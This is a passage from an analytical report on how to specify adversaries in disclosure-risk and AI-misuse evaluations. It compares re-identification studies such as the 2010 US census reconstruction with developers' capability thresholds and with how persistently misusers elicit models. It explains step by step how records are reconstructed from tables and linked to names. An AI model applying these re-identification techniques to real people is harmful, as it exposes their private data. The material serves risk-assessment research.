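Here *TPR* is recall, *FMR* is the share of findable people the attacker matches to the wrong profile, and *FPIR* is the share of unfindable people for whom the attacker names anyone at all. Suppose these rates are 50%, 5% and 1%. If half the targets are findable, precision is 89%. If only one in a hundred is findable, precision drops to 32%, because false alarms from the other 99 outnumber the correct matches. An attacker can restore precision by naming someone only in the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could keep precision at 90% and still identify about 9% of the findable people.

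Their recall figures are probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous. Users who link their accounts may not mind being found, and two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training.

The experiments also used online text, which is full of incidental detail, whereas agencies deliberately make census files coarse. The study is therefore not evidence that anyone could identify people in published census samples. It does show that an assumption about effort can fail without any new method of attack. The researchers point out that their models used clues a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but at a lower cost.

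An adversary specification can also go out of date. "No specialist skills" describes what a person knows, but the risk depends on what that person can get done. A specification would stay useful for longer if it also stated how much help the adversary can buy, at what price and on what date.

### Novices, experts and states in developers' frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Many of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe the person the model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to novices and experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) describes well-resourced teams and people with basic technical backgrounds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the actor's resources. METR, a non-profit evaluator, quotes other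 developers' wording in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Anyone recruiting participants for a test would find most of these descriptions incomplete:

| Developer | Person or group in the threshold | What a recruiter would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Which subjects are relevant, and how much laboratory experience is too much |
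| OpenAI | "Expert" | Whether a new PhD is enough, and in what subject |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science or engineering degrees | Whether a software engineer counts, how large the group is, and how long it has |
| Anthropic | Well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Team size, time and the exact budget |
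| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Any level of skill, and what counts as medium |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled actor, medium-skilled actor with a science or technical education, or expert with a PhD | What "low-skilled" means, and everyone's time and money |
| Meta | Small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors, or well-resourced groups of high-skill actors | Numbers of people, qualifications and budgets |
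| G42 | Individual with only introductory biology experience | Time and money |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, comes closest to describing skill in terms a recruiter could use. Google's threshold instead describes the actor's resources and leaves skill open, so an actor with $50,000 might be a virologist or someone who has never entered a laboratory. In July 2026, a Google DeepMind vice president told Axios that the company's models had not reached a critical capability level. For chemical and biological weapons, it is hard to know which actors this reassurance covers, because the threshold gives no figure for "medium resourced".

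Similar terms can also describe different people. Anthropic gives a completed degree as an example of a basic technical background, but the study in which more than 500 non-experts planned attacks excluded anyone with a relevant degree, so a finding of no uplift in that study wouldn't show that a model was below Anthropic's threshold. "Expert" covers an even wider range. Microsoft uses it to mean someone with a PhD-level education, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

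State programmes have largely disappeared from these thresholds. Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025 (Anthropic 2026, change log). In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons to match more closely the threat it was concerned about, and the current version describes a team without saying whether a state backs it. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices covers attacks by non-state actors, and Google's chemical and biological thresholds don't mention states. A state programme might count as a "well-resourced team", but the team in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars, and a large state could spend far more.

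The wording affected how Anthropic classified a model in 2026. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both judgements can be true, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for earlier models, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the later decision, encouraged the company to develop new tests for this threshold with third parties and to run more evaluations with human participants. Such a study would be difficult to staff because it would need several well-funded teams and, ideally, some of the few hundred specialists to compare them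 with.

OpenAI and Google don't specify an attacker in their cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's highest level includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. If a model needs so little direction, the user's skill hardly matters, and the specification has to cover money, access and the number of attempts in more detail.

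### How hard a misuser will push the model

A tester who gives up too early will underestimate what a persistent misuser could get from a model. OpenAI says its tests aim at "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". It adjusts the tests to the access it expects people to have, for example by training the model further if it plans to release the weights. It also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better techniques.

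The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which helps developers comply with the AI Act, sets a similar standard. It asks developers to match the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve. Like "reasonably likely" in UK data protection law, "realistically" rules out far-fetched attackers and allows the standard to rise as technology improves. But neither term is quantified, so two developers could follow the EU code in good faith, one by spending a day on prompts and the other by spending three months on tools and further training.

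Google acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing its risks. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester collects several answers and keeps the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Still, any patient misuser can keep retrying, which amounts to best-of-N on a larger scale.

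### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If tries are independent, an adversary with a 2% chance of success per try has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The chance passes one half at the 35th try. If the chance per try is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 63%.

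A short test can therefore miss a serious risk. Suppose testers make 50 attempts and all fail. A success rate of 5.8% would produce that result one time in 20, so the test can't confidently rule out rates below about 6%. But at a rate of 5.8%, an adversary who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. If each attempt cost as much as one of Lermen and colleagues' searches, 100 attempts would cost between $100 and $400. A specification with a $10,000 adversary budget and only five test attempts is therefore inconsistent, unless something other than money limits the number of attempts.

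The formula gives the wrong answer when attempts are not independent. These invented cases all start from a 2% chance of success on the first try, averaged over attackers or tasks:

| How the attempts are related | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try is independent | 87% |
| Half the attackers have a 4% chance each time, and the rest have none | 49% |
| The model always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the others | 2% |
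| After each failure, there is a 10% chance that the developer blocks the attacker for good | 17% |
| The attacker learns, so the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each try | 99.9% |

The second and third cases arise when failures have a common cause. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, asking it a hundred times won't help. For a given average success rate, repetition is less likely to work when the rate varies between tasks or attackers. Testers can look for this variation by running each task many times and reporting the results for each task. If they publish only the average, readers can't tell the first three cases apart.

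A provider can block attackers only on a hosted service, and an attacker who opens new accounts regains some of the lost attempts. For an open-weight model, only the attacker's time, money and patience limit the number of attempts. An attacker's learning between attempts is harder to measure, because automated tests usually start each attempt afresh, whereas a person remembers what went wrong.

Repetition also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once whether an attempt has worked. A novice with 100 plausible sets of instructions, two of them correct, can't tell which two they are, and choosing one at random brings the chance of success back to 2%. Testing each set in a laboratory could take weeks and use up materials, so the novice may be able to make far fewer physical attempts than queries to the model. A specification should therefore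 limit queries and physical attempts separately, and state how the adversary would tell a good answer from a bad one.

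## Deciding what the adversary already knows and has

An intruder with plenty of skill, time and money still needs something to match against the released file, so statisticians have to decide which key variables to assume the intruder holds. They underestimate the risk if they leave out one that outsiders have, and they blur or withhold useful data unnecessarily if they include many that nobody has.

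### How agencies chose key variables

When Elliot and Dale reviewed earlier studies for Statistics Netherlands's 1999 volume, they found that researchers had mostly chosen key variables ad hoc. One American team used 15 without explaining why. A Canadian team used geography and four others that it considered reasonably representative. Marsh and colleagues used eight of the kind they thought commercial databases might hold. A German team used the variables that appeared in both a directory of academics and a census-type survey.

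The criticism is a little unfair to the German team. Blien and colleagues first listed the sources an intruder could use, then chose the directory because it shared more variables with the survey than any other relevant handbook.

Elliot and Dale wanted agencies to start with the intruder and ask where the information would come from. They described three kinds of source:

- **Public information**, such as electoral registers, telephone directories and registers of professions.
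- **Personal knowledge.** A brief acquaintance usually reveals someone's sex and ethnic group, and perhaps their occupation and rough age. A long friendship can reveal the make-up of the whole household.
- **Organisations' databases**, such as those of marketing firms and benefit offices.

An intruder may also have response knowledge, which means knowing that the target is in the file. This matters most for sample surveys.

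Data divergence, the differences between two sources or between a source and the world, works against the intruder. People make mistakes on forms, clerks code the same job differently, and a register may be years out of date. Divergence usually prevents a match, but not if both sources are wrong in the same way, as when someone gives the same false age to both.

Elliot and Dale judged a key's quality by how finely it divides the population, how rarely people or clerks record it wrongly, and how stable it is over time. They also considered skew. Almost every British household had its own inside toilet, so "yes" told an intruder nearly nothing, while "no" singled out a small group. The number of rooms was a poor key because people often misreported it. Combining quality with availability gives a grid:

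| | Intruders usually have it | Intruders seldom have it |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Prime key: expect it in every attack | Critical key: few intruders have it, but it helps those who do |
| Low quality | Background key: easy to get, but unreliable or unstable | Inefficient key: hard to get and of little use |

### Matching against a real directory

The German project was unusual because it used real outside data and could check every match. The project's full report, *Die faktische Anonymität von Mikrodaten* (Müller, Blien and colleagues, 1991), describes two experiments with the microcensus, an official survey of 1% of the population. The researchers had 169,368 records from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, with names and addresses removed but little else changed. They sent the record numbers of their matches to a trustee at the state statistical office, who checked them against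 the names, so the researchers never learned who anyone was.

In the first experiment, the intruder's file was the directory of academics, which had 7,983 entries and ten key variables, including year of birth, occupation, region and degree subject. Exact matching produced only 14 one-to-one matches, even though 79% of the 3,099 survey records that could have belonged to the kind of people in the directory had a unique combination of values. Four of the matches were correct, a precision of 29%. The trustee found that 53 people were in both files, so the attack had identified about 8% of them.

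Data divergence was the main reason. For 43 of the 53 people, the two files disagreed on at least one key. Some entries had no single right coding. For example, the head of a university hospital is both a professor and a doctor, and nobody knew which job that person had given the survey interviewer. The team found those four people only by trying 16 combinations of alternative codings. When they replaced the detailed region with the state, they found none.

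Blien and colleagues put the cost at about 61,000 marks, or about 15,000 marks per correct match. About 44,000 marks of the total went on converting the directory's text into survey categories. A language model could now do much of that work cheaply, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer in the survey.

The second experiment used a social science survey of 2,685 people that shared 35 variables with the microcensus. It produced 35 one-to-one matches, all of them wrong. Ten people were in both files, and the researchers used them to test response knowledge. They assumed that the intruder knew these ten had taken part, and then added keys in stages:

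1. With five keys on which both files agreed for all ten people, each person fitted between 100 and 881 microcensus records.
2. With 13 keys, six people fitted no record at all. The other four fitted only records that belonged to somebody else.
3. With 21 keys, one person fitted exactly one record, and it was the wrong one.

An intruder would have had no reason to doubt that last match, because the person was in the file and only one record fitted. In the invented case of Anna Berg, the vet with a long-term illness, response knowledge made the match certain only because both sources described her the same way.

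Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, so Müller and colleagues looked at a German survey that gave the same people the same questionnaire three times, a month apart. Only 22% gave identical answers in the first and second rounds to 11 questions on topics such as age, education, job and income. If each answer agrees with probability *r*, independently of the others, all *k* answers agree with probability *r*^*k*, so 22% for 11 questions implies an *r* of about 0.87. With 21 questions, the chance of complete agreement would fall to about 5%. Matching on more answers makes a record more distinctive, but it also makes an exact search more likely to miss the right one.

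These results are good evidence that counting unique records overstates the risk from exact matching, but weaker evidence about an intruder who can tolerate errors. Paass's method, which allows for errors, also did badly with the directory, but it used only a handful of ordinary characteristics.

Müller and colleagues also wrote that a single person would be easy to find if the person belonged to a very small, recognisable group, the file gave detailed geography, the intruder knew that the person was in the file, and the file recorded the person's characteristics just as the intruder expected. They thought this combination was extremely rare in sample surveys but still recommended guarding against it.

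### Surveying the data environment

As part of the same project, the German team surveyed public registers and asked address dealers what they sold. The dealers offered addresses for about 130 marks per thousand, but few included the person's age. Their lists of "affluent" people were guesses based on occupation. Up to 40% of telephone book entries changed within a year. Combining registers added variables, but each new register reduced the number of people who appeared in all of them.

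*Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios* (Elliot, Mackey and Purdam, 2011) describes a more systematic version, called data environment analysis, which the University of Manchester developed with ONS funding. Researchers catalogue the information intruders could use, then build disclosure scenarios from the catalogue.

Researchers inferred what databases contain, without seeing them, mainly by collecting forms. If a bank's application form asks for marital status in five categories, the bank's database probably uses the same five. They also filled in web forms for fictitious people, stopping when a site asked for payment details. In another exercise, an independent researcher gets a list of variables and finds as much public information as possible before a deadline. To cover personal knowledge, other studies examine what colleagues and neighbours know about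 each other.

Software then compares the catalogue with the file that the agency wants to release. If an outside database has six categories of employment and the file has only "employed" and "not employed", the two-category version becomes the key. The user also decides how common a variable must be across the databases before it counts. At a threshold of zero, a variable counts if even one database contains it, while at a high threshold the intruder is assumed to have only the variables that most databases contain.

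Elliot and colleagues score how hard public sources are to use by adding points for the mode of access (1 to 4), the scope of access (1 to 3) and the price (1 to 3). They class a total of 3 or 4 as low cost, and 8 or more as medium to high cost. They call the scheme very rudimentary, and its totals can mislead. An expensive database that anyone can download whole scores 5 (1 + 1 + 3), the same as a free one that people must consult at a local office (3 + 1 + 1). An intruder with little money could use only the free one, so an agency would do better to score money and effort separately.

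The Manchester team's work led to standard lists of key variables, and UKAN's *ADF Companion Document A* gives a selection. The table shows two pairs of lists, one for public records about a particular group of people and one for commercial databases:

| Source | Intruder with fewer resources | Intruder with more resources |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Home address, broad ethnic group, age, sex, qualifications, occupation, workplace | The same, plus housing tenure and type of accommodation |
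| Commercial databases | One database: home address, age, sex, marital status, cars, dependent children, tenure, economic status, social grade, household composition | Several linked databases: the same, plus type of accommodation, religion, rooms, income, transport to work, highest qualification, limiting long-term illness, workplace |

An intruder who puts more effort into public records gains only two more variables, but one who buys several commercial databases gains eight. An agency might otherwise have treated two of those eight, income and long-term illness, as secrets to protect, but an intruder who already has them can use them as keys to match records.

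UKAN warns that the lists go out of date and suit official statistics released under licence, not open data. A file that fails a check against them probably has a problem, but one that passes may still be unsafe because an intruder may know something that isn't on any list.

### Three sources that publishers missed

In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, gave researchers medical records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It removed the names but left each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that the governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge, so she bought the city's voter list for $20. Six people on it had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code. She used those three details to find his medical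 record. The commission had overlooked the voter list, a cheap public source that linked the details left in the records to names.

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, re-examined the case in *The 'Re-Identification' of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). He pointed out that the list left out a large share of Cambridge's residents, so no one could use it to prove that Weld was the only man in the ZIP code with his date of birth. In his view, Weld was probably identifiable only because he was a public figure whose collapse and hospital visit had been in the news.

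To illustrate how much the gap might matter, suppose the list omitted 4,000 men in the ZIP code (an invented figure) whose birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years. The expected number who shared Weld's birth date would be 4,000/18,262, or about 0.22, so there would be a 20% chance that at least one of them did. By Skinner's rule, the match would still be correct about 90% of the time, which for an ordinary resident would make it a strong lead but not proof.

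Barth-Jones is right that the case doesn't prove a voter list can identify anybody with certainty. But his objection does little to show that Weld himself was protected. As governor, Weld was a state employee, so an intruder could reasonably assume that he was in the file. A double with a different insurer would not have been in it and could not have caused a mistake. News reports also gave the date of Weld's hospital visit, which the intruder could check against the record. The commission had therefore missed two sources, the voter list and the newspapers. Weld also closely fits Müller and colleagues' description of the person who is easy to find.

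AOL made a different mistake in August 2006, when it published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users. It had replaced each username with a number, but all of a user's searches carried the same number. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, read the searches of user 4417749. She had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for houses sold in a particular development and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters identified her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. The outside information they needed was who lived in the town, which a telephone directory could supply. AOL had treated the username as the identifier and missed the names and places in the searches. The reporters verified the match by asking Arnold, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Marsh and colleagues' formula left out this way of verifying a match.

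Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 subscribers in October 2006, for a competition to improve its recommendations. It had removed the customers' details and argued that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find their own records reliably, because the file was only a sample and contained deliberate changes. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov tested this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). They scored each subscriber by how well the ratings and dates matched what an intruder knew, gave more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it scored far higher than the next. Eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of subscribers.

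Netflix had missed the Internet Movie Database as a source. People rate films there in public, sometimes under their own names. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the ratings of about 50 of its users with the Netflix file and found two very strong matches. They had no trusted party to confirm the matches, so the 99% figure measures how distinctive the records were, not how many subscribers an outsider could name.

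Extra information helped this attack, whereas extra keys made the German team's exact matching fail. One reason for the difference is that a single wrong rating lowered a candidate's score without ruling the candidate out. The other is that the file covered thousands of films, most of which few people had rated, so a handful of correct ratings outweighed the errors. An agency can't safely conclude from the German experiments that divergence will protect a file of purchases, journeys or searches.

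Data environment analysis would almost certainly have found the voter list. It might have missed the film ratings, because Elliot and colleagues saw a good case for letting statistical agencies disregard information that people voluntarily publish about themselves. An intruder can use that information no matter who published it, though the exemption may be a fair division of legal responsibility. UKAN's lists, by contrast, include a sweep of online CVs and dating sites. AOL could have found its problem without a survey, by reading some of the searches.

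### What AI misusers already have

AI evaluators have to consider the objects and people available to an adversary, as well as information. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Each actor already has some of these, and a model may provide others.

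How much an adversary still lacks varies greatly by actor and by type of harm. A model can explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who will still have no centrifuges or fissile material. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what it needs, so help with design or procurement could matter to it. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and recovered 16 working ones after testing nearly 300. They needed expert staff, specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory, so the result is better evidence of what a similar laboratory could do than of what novices could do. Most of the work in a cyberattack is digital, so a model can do much of it itself.

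An actor often needs every component, but the ladder, though useful, could suggest that one rung makes up for another. Suppose a task requires both good instructions and the practical skill to carry them out. A model raises a novice's chance of getting good instructions from 10% to 80%, but the novice has only a 2% chance of carrying them out, so the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. The model raises a trained team's chance of getting good instructions from 60% to 90%, and the team has a 50% chance of carrying them out, so its overall chance rises from 30% to 45%. The novice's chance increases by a larger factor, eight compared with one and a half, but the team gains 15 percentage points compared with the novice's 1.4.

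CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, but doesn't explain how to find out what each of them has. The Manchester methods suggest some ways to do it:

| Resource | What to specify | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Search time, languages, access to paid sources | Give an independent researcher a topic and a deadline, and record what they find |
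| Other models | Which hosted and open-weight models, in which versions | Run the same harmless proxy tasks on every model the actor could get |
| Tools | Software, computing power, agents that can use them | Catalogue what is free or on sale, with prices |
| Helpers | How many, with what skills, paid or unpaid | Study past cases, and survey people about the skills of friends and colleagues |
| Equipment and materials | What the actor owns, can buy or can use at work | Examine suppliers' order forms without buying, and interview laboratory managers |
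| Hands-on experience | Which techniques, how often and how recently | Survey students and technicians, and give some of them a practical test on harmless tasks |

The inventory's entry for other models needs the most care, because a developer can easily overlook its competitors' products. An actor can also use several models together, each for the part of the work it does best. Testing models one at a time would miss what they can do together, just as an agency that checks registers separately would miss what an intruder could learn by linking them. The same inventory should determine what a control group may use.

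Elliot and Dale's grid helps evaluators decide where to focus. Web access resembles a prime key because nearly every actor has it, so evaluators can assume it. Practical experience and specialised equipment are more like critical keys because few people have them, but those who do may be much closer to causing harm. A survey that reported only the typical person's resources would miss these people.

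Surveys should also record which resources occur together. If one person in 100 has the relevant training and one in 1,000 can use the equipment, multiplying these rates gives an estimate that one in 100,000 has both. But people with the training often work where the equipment is, so the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. The German team had to consider the same kind of overlap when it combined registers.

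Paass's method worked far better on artificial data than on a real directory. Better outside data can also make an attack far more accurate, as the Census Bureau found with its 2010 tables, so a test needs outside data of realistic quality. The gap between instructions and practice is an AI counterpart to data divergence, and CSIS reports an example from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step task. The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect or show what later models can do, but it is a good reason not to treat a written plan as a finished task.

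An evaluator who relies on this gap should say what would close it. Müller and colleagues did this for their own conclusion, arguing that cheaper computing would not make mass matching practical, but that large, detailed, machine-readable files of named people, compatible with official data, might. They wrote that if such files became easy to get, agencies would need new studies of the cost of an attack. For a biological threat, the equivalent change might be a service that carries out laboratory work to order, or a model that can watch a novice work and correct mistakes.

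## Choosing attack routes and a baseline: the 2010 US census

Listing what intruders know doesn't show how they will use it. For its 2010 census, the US Census Bureau took care to stop people matching individual records, but gave less attention to attackers who might reconstruct those records from published tables. Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested this route on the Bureau's tables in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They trace the weakness to statistical agencies' half-century-old assumption that adding people up into tables makes data inherently safer than individual records, so tables need less protection.

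The Bureau's rules for 2010 reflected that assumption:

| | Public microdata | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | A 10% sample | Everyone counted |
| Smallest area shown | 100,000 people | A census block, sometimes with a single resident |
| Smallest category shown | 10,000 people nationally | No minimum |

Both products came from a file in which the Bureau had already swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby. Someone who found a lone resident in a table therefore couldn't be sure the entry was genuine. But the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from this file, nearly 500 for each of the country's 309 million residents. The more counts it published, the fewer sets of records could have produced them all.

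### Working back from tables to records

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, criticise the Bureau's study, but they also show how little mathematics the basic method needs. One of their examples is a Manhattan block that had 50 women aged 22 to 24. The census asks about race and Hispanic origin separately, and the tables break each group down by both. Suppose they gave the following counts (the total of 50 is real, but the breakdown is invented):

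| Women aged 22 to 24 in the block | Count |
|---|---|
| White | 30 |
| White and not Hispanic | 26 |
| Asian | 12 |
| Black | 5 |
| Some other race | 3 |
| Hispanic, of any race | 6 |

An attacker could recover the individual records in three steps:

1. Of the 30 White women, 26 are not Hispanic, so four are.
2. Six women are Hispanic altogether, so the other two belong to a different race.
3. Further tables give the number of residents of each race in the whole block, with and without Hispanic people. If the two numbers are the same for Asian residents and for Black residents, neither group includes anyone Hispanic, so the two remaining women must be of "some other race".

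The attacker now has 50 complete records that no table listed: 26 non-Hispanic White women, four Hispanic White women, 12 Asian women, five Black women, and three women of some other race, two of them Hispanic. The subtraction in step 1 works in every block. As Muralidhar and Ruggles note, an attacker can therefore reconstruct the record of every White person, and White people make up over 74% of the population.

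Where subtraction leaves some doubt, an attacker can treat the tables as a set of equations. Two sexes, 38 age bands, 63 racial categories and two answers on Hispanic origin give 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 possible combinations for a resident. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the number of residents with each combination. Every published count is then a sum of some of the *x*s, and software can search for non-negative whole numbers that satisfy all the equations.

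If several solutions fit the tables equally well, the software might find a wrong one. Abowd and colleagues therefore also had it search for the two solutions that differed most. If even those were identical, only one set of records could have produced the tables, and an attacker would know this without seeing any confidential data.

Using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, they found a single solution for 70% of inhabited blocks. Many of these blocks were small, so together they held only 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. In the other blocks, the reconstruction still had the right sexes and age bands, which the tables give directly, and could be wrong only about race and ethnicity.

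An earlier version of the attack left out two tables about race and found a single solution for blocks containing 82.9 million people. Adding the tables raised that number by 14.3 million. Each count the agency publishes rules out some sets of records and never restores any, so publishing more can only reduce an attacker's uncertainty. A reviewer who looked at either race table alone might well have seen nothing wrong with it.

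This method recovers the swapped file, which differs somewhat from people's answers. When ages in the same band counted as a match, the swapped file agreed with the original for 96.4% of records overall, but for only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Swapping therefore gave some protection in the smallest blocks and very little elsewhere.

### Attaching names

To learn anything about a named person, the attacker needs a second file with names, addresses, sexes and ages. Abowd and colleagues tried two. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age band. The other file, which represented an attacker with much better information than those companies sold, came from the confidential census itself and held everything the attacker needed except race and ethnicity.

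In both tests, software paired each named person with a reconstructed record of the same block, sex and age, and assigned the record's race and ethnicity to that person. The researchers then checked these inferences against people's real answers. With the commercial file, the software paired 166.1 million people and got 68.5 million right, a precision of 41.2%. With the census-quality file, it paired 267.8 million and got 208.5 million right, a precision of 77.9%. Both tests used the same tables and method, so better outside data alone tripled the number of correct inferences.

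The researchers also replaced the reconstruction with the true census records, to see the most that any release of these details could reveal. Precision rose only to 49.4% with the commercial file and 86.1% with the better file. The attacker with commercial data was therefore already fairly close to the limit, and was held back mainly by the quality of that data rather than by the Bureau's protection.

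### What an attacker could have guessed anyway

An attacker can correctly infer something about a person without any leak of that person's answers. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, reported that they were White. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if that resident had not answered the census. Abowd and colleagues argue that an agency should prevent only the inferences that depend on a person's own answers.

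Their baseline is therefore counterfactual. They compare what an attacker can infer from the published data with what the same attacker could have inferred if the Bureau had published the same tables without that person's record. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, liken this to comparing patients who take a medicine with patients who take a placebo. Comparing what the attacker could infer before and after publication would class too many inferences as breaches. For instance, when a large study established that smoking causes cancer, insurers could raise the premiums of smokers who had never taken part, but the study couldn't have revealed those smokers' confidential answers, because they hadn't given any.

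To apply this baseline exactly, the Bureau would have had to remove each person in turn, then swap, tabulate and attack the data again. That would have taken far too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues approximated the baseline with two kinds of guesser. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, a guesser who always names the most common group is right about nine people and wrong about the tenth. A guesser who picks groups in proportion to their numbers does somewhat worse overall but has a chance of being right about minorities. The researchers calculated the second guesser's precision as Σ*p*², where each *p* is one group's share of the block. Here that is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. This slightly overstates the guesser's precision, because the shares include the target's own answer.

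Judged on the whole population, the attack looks almost useless. Guessing the most common group did better than the attack when the attacker had commercial data (45.9% against 41.2%) and almost as well when the attacker had census-quality data (76.6% against 77.9%).

Guessing that a person belongs to the most common racial group on their block fails for people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues give the example of an Alabama block with 16 residents, 12 of them Black and four White. Only one of the 16 was a man in his late sixties, and he was White. Someone who knew his address, sex and age could have learned his race from the tables, whereas the guess would have been wrong. If he had not taken part in the census, the tables would have shown no man of that age.

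The researchers looked separately at everyone in this position. The members of this most exposed group had a race or ethnicity that differed from the commonest in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. The table gives the precision of each method:

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | Most exposed, commercial data | Most exposed, census-quality data |
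|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the commonest group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| True census records | 49.4% | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing the most common group scores low largely by definition, since the people being scored are those for whom that guess is wrong. The 95% does reflect the attack's accuracy, because it means that when the attack matched someone unusual, it nearly always recovered the unusual answer out of more than a hundred possible ones.

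The national average hid this because the exposed group is small. With census-quality data, the attack made 2.24 million more correct inferences in that group than guessing the most common group did. Across all 267.8 million people the attack paired with a record, those extra inferences raise overall precision by only 0.8 percentage points. Less extreme exposure was much more widespread. For 23.8 million people outside the most common group in blocks of fewer than 100 residents, the attack's precision was above 50%, while guessing the most common group was almost always wrong.

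### How many people the attack reached

The 95% figure covers only the people the attack matched, so it should be reported with a figure for the whole target group. The most exposed group had 3.364 million members, but even with census-quality data the attack matched only 2.418 million of them, or 72%. Using the swapped file itself produced the same number of matches, so swapping protected the other 946,000, rather than any failure of reconstruction. The attack was right about 2.301 million people, or 68% of the group. Abowd and colleagues' abstract describes correct inferences for 3.4 million people "with 95% accuracy", which a reader could easily take to mean 3.2 million correct answers.

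The attacker with commercial data correctly identified far fewer people. The commercial file had the right block for only 908,000 members of the group. The attack matched 587,000 of these and was right about 560,000, which is a precision of 95.4% but only one in six of the whole group. That precision leaves out people whom the file placed in the wrong block. A real attacker couldn't have removed those people beforehand, so the attacker's precision would have been lower.

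### The dispute over what the attack proved

Before the full study appeared, the Bureau described an earlier version of the attack in talks and court documents. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) thought the method did "little better than a roll of the dice".

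Ruggles and Van Riper mainly objected that the Bureau had no baseline. It reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but didn't estimate how many would have matched by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a randomly chosen combination of sex and age was present in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a baseline of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

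Random guessing does so well because many people live in large blocks. If there were 180 equally common combinations of sex and age, the probability that a block of *N* people contained a particular one would be 1 − (179/180)^*N*. That is about 75% for a block of 250 people, but about 3% for a block of five. In Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation, random guesses of sex and age succeeded 2.6% of the time in blocks with fewer than ten residents. The Bureau's reconstruction matched just over 20% of people in such blocks, even though its matches also had to agree on race and ethnicity.

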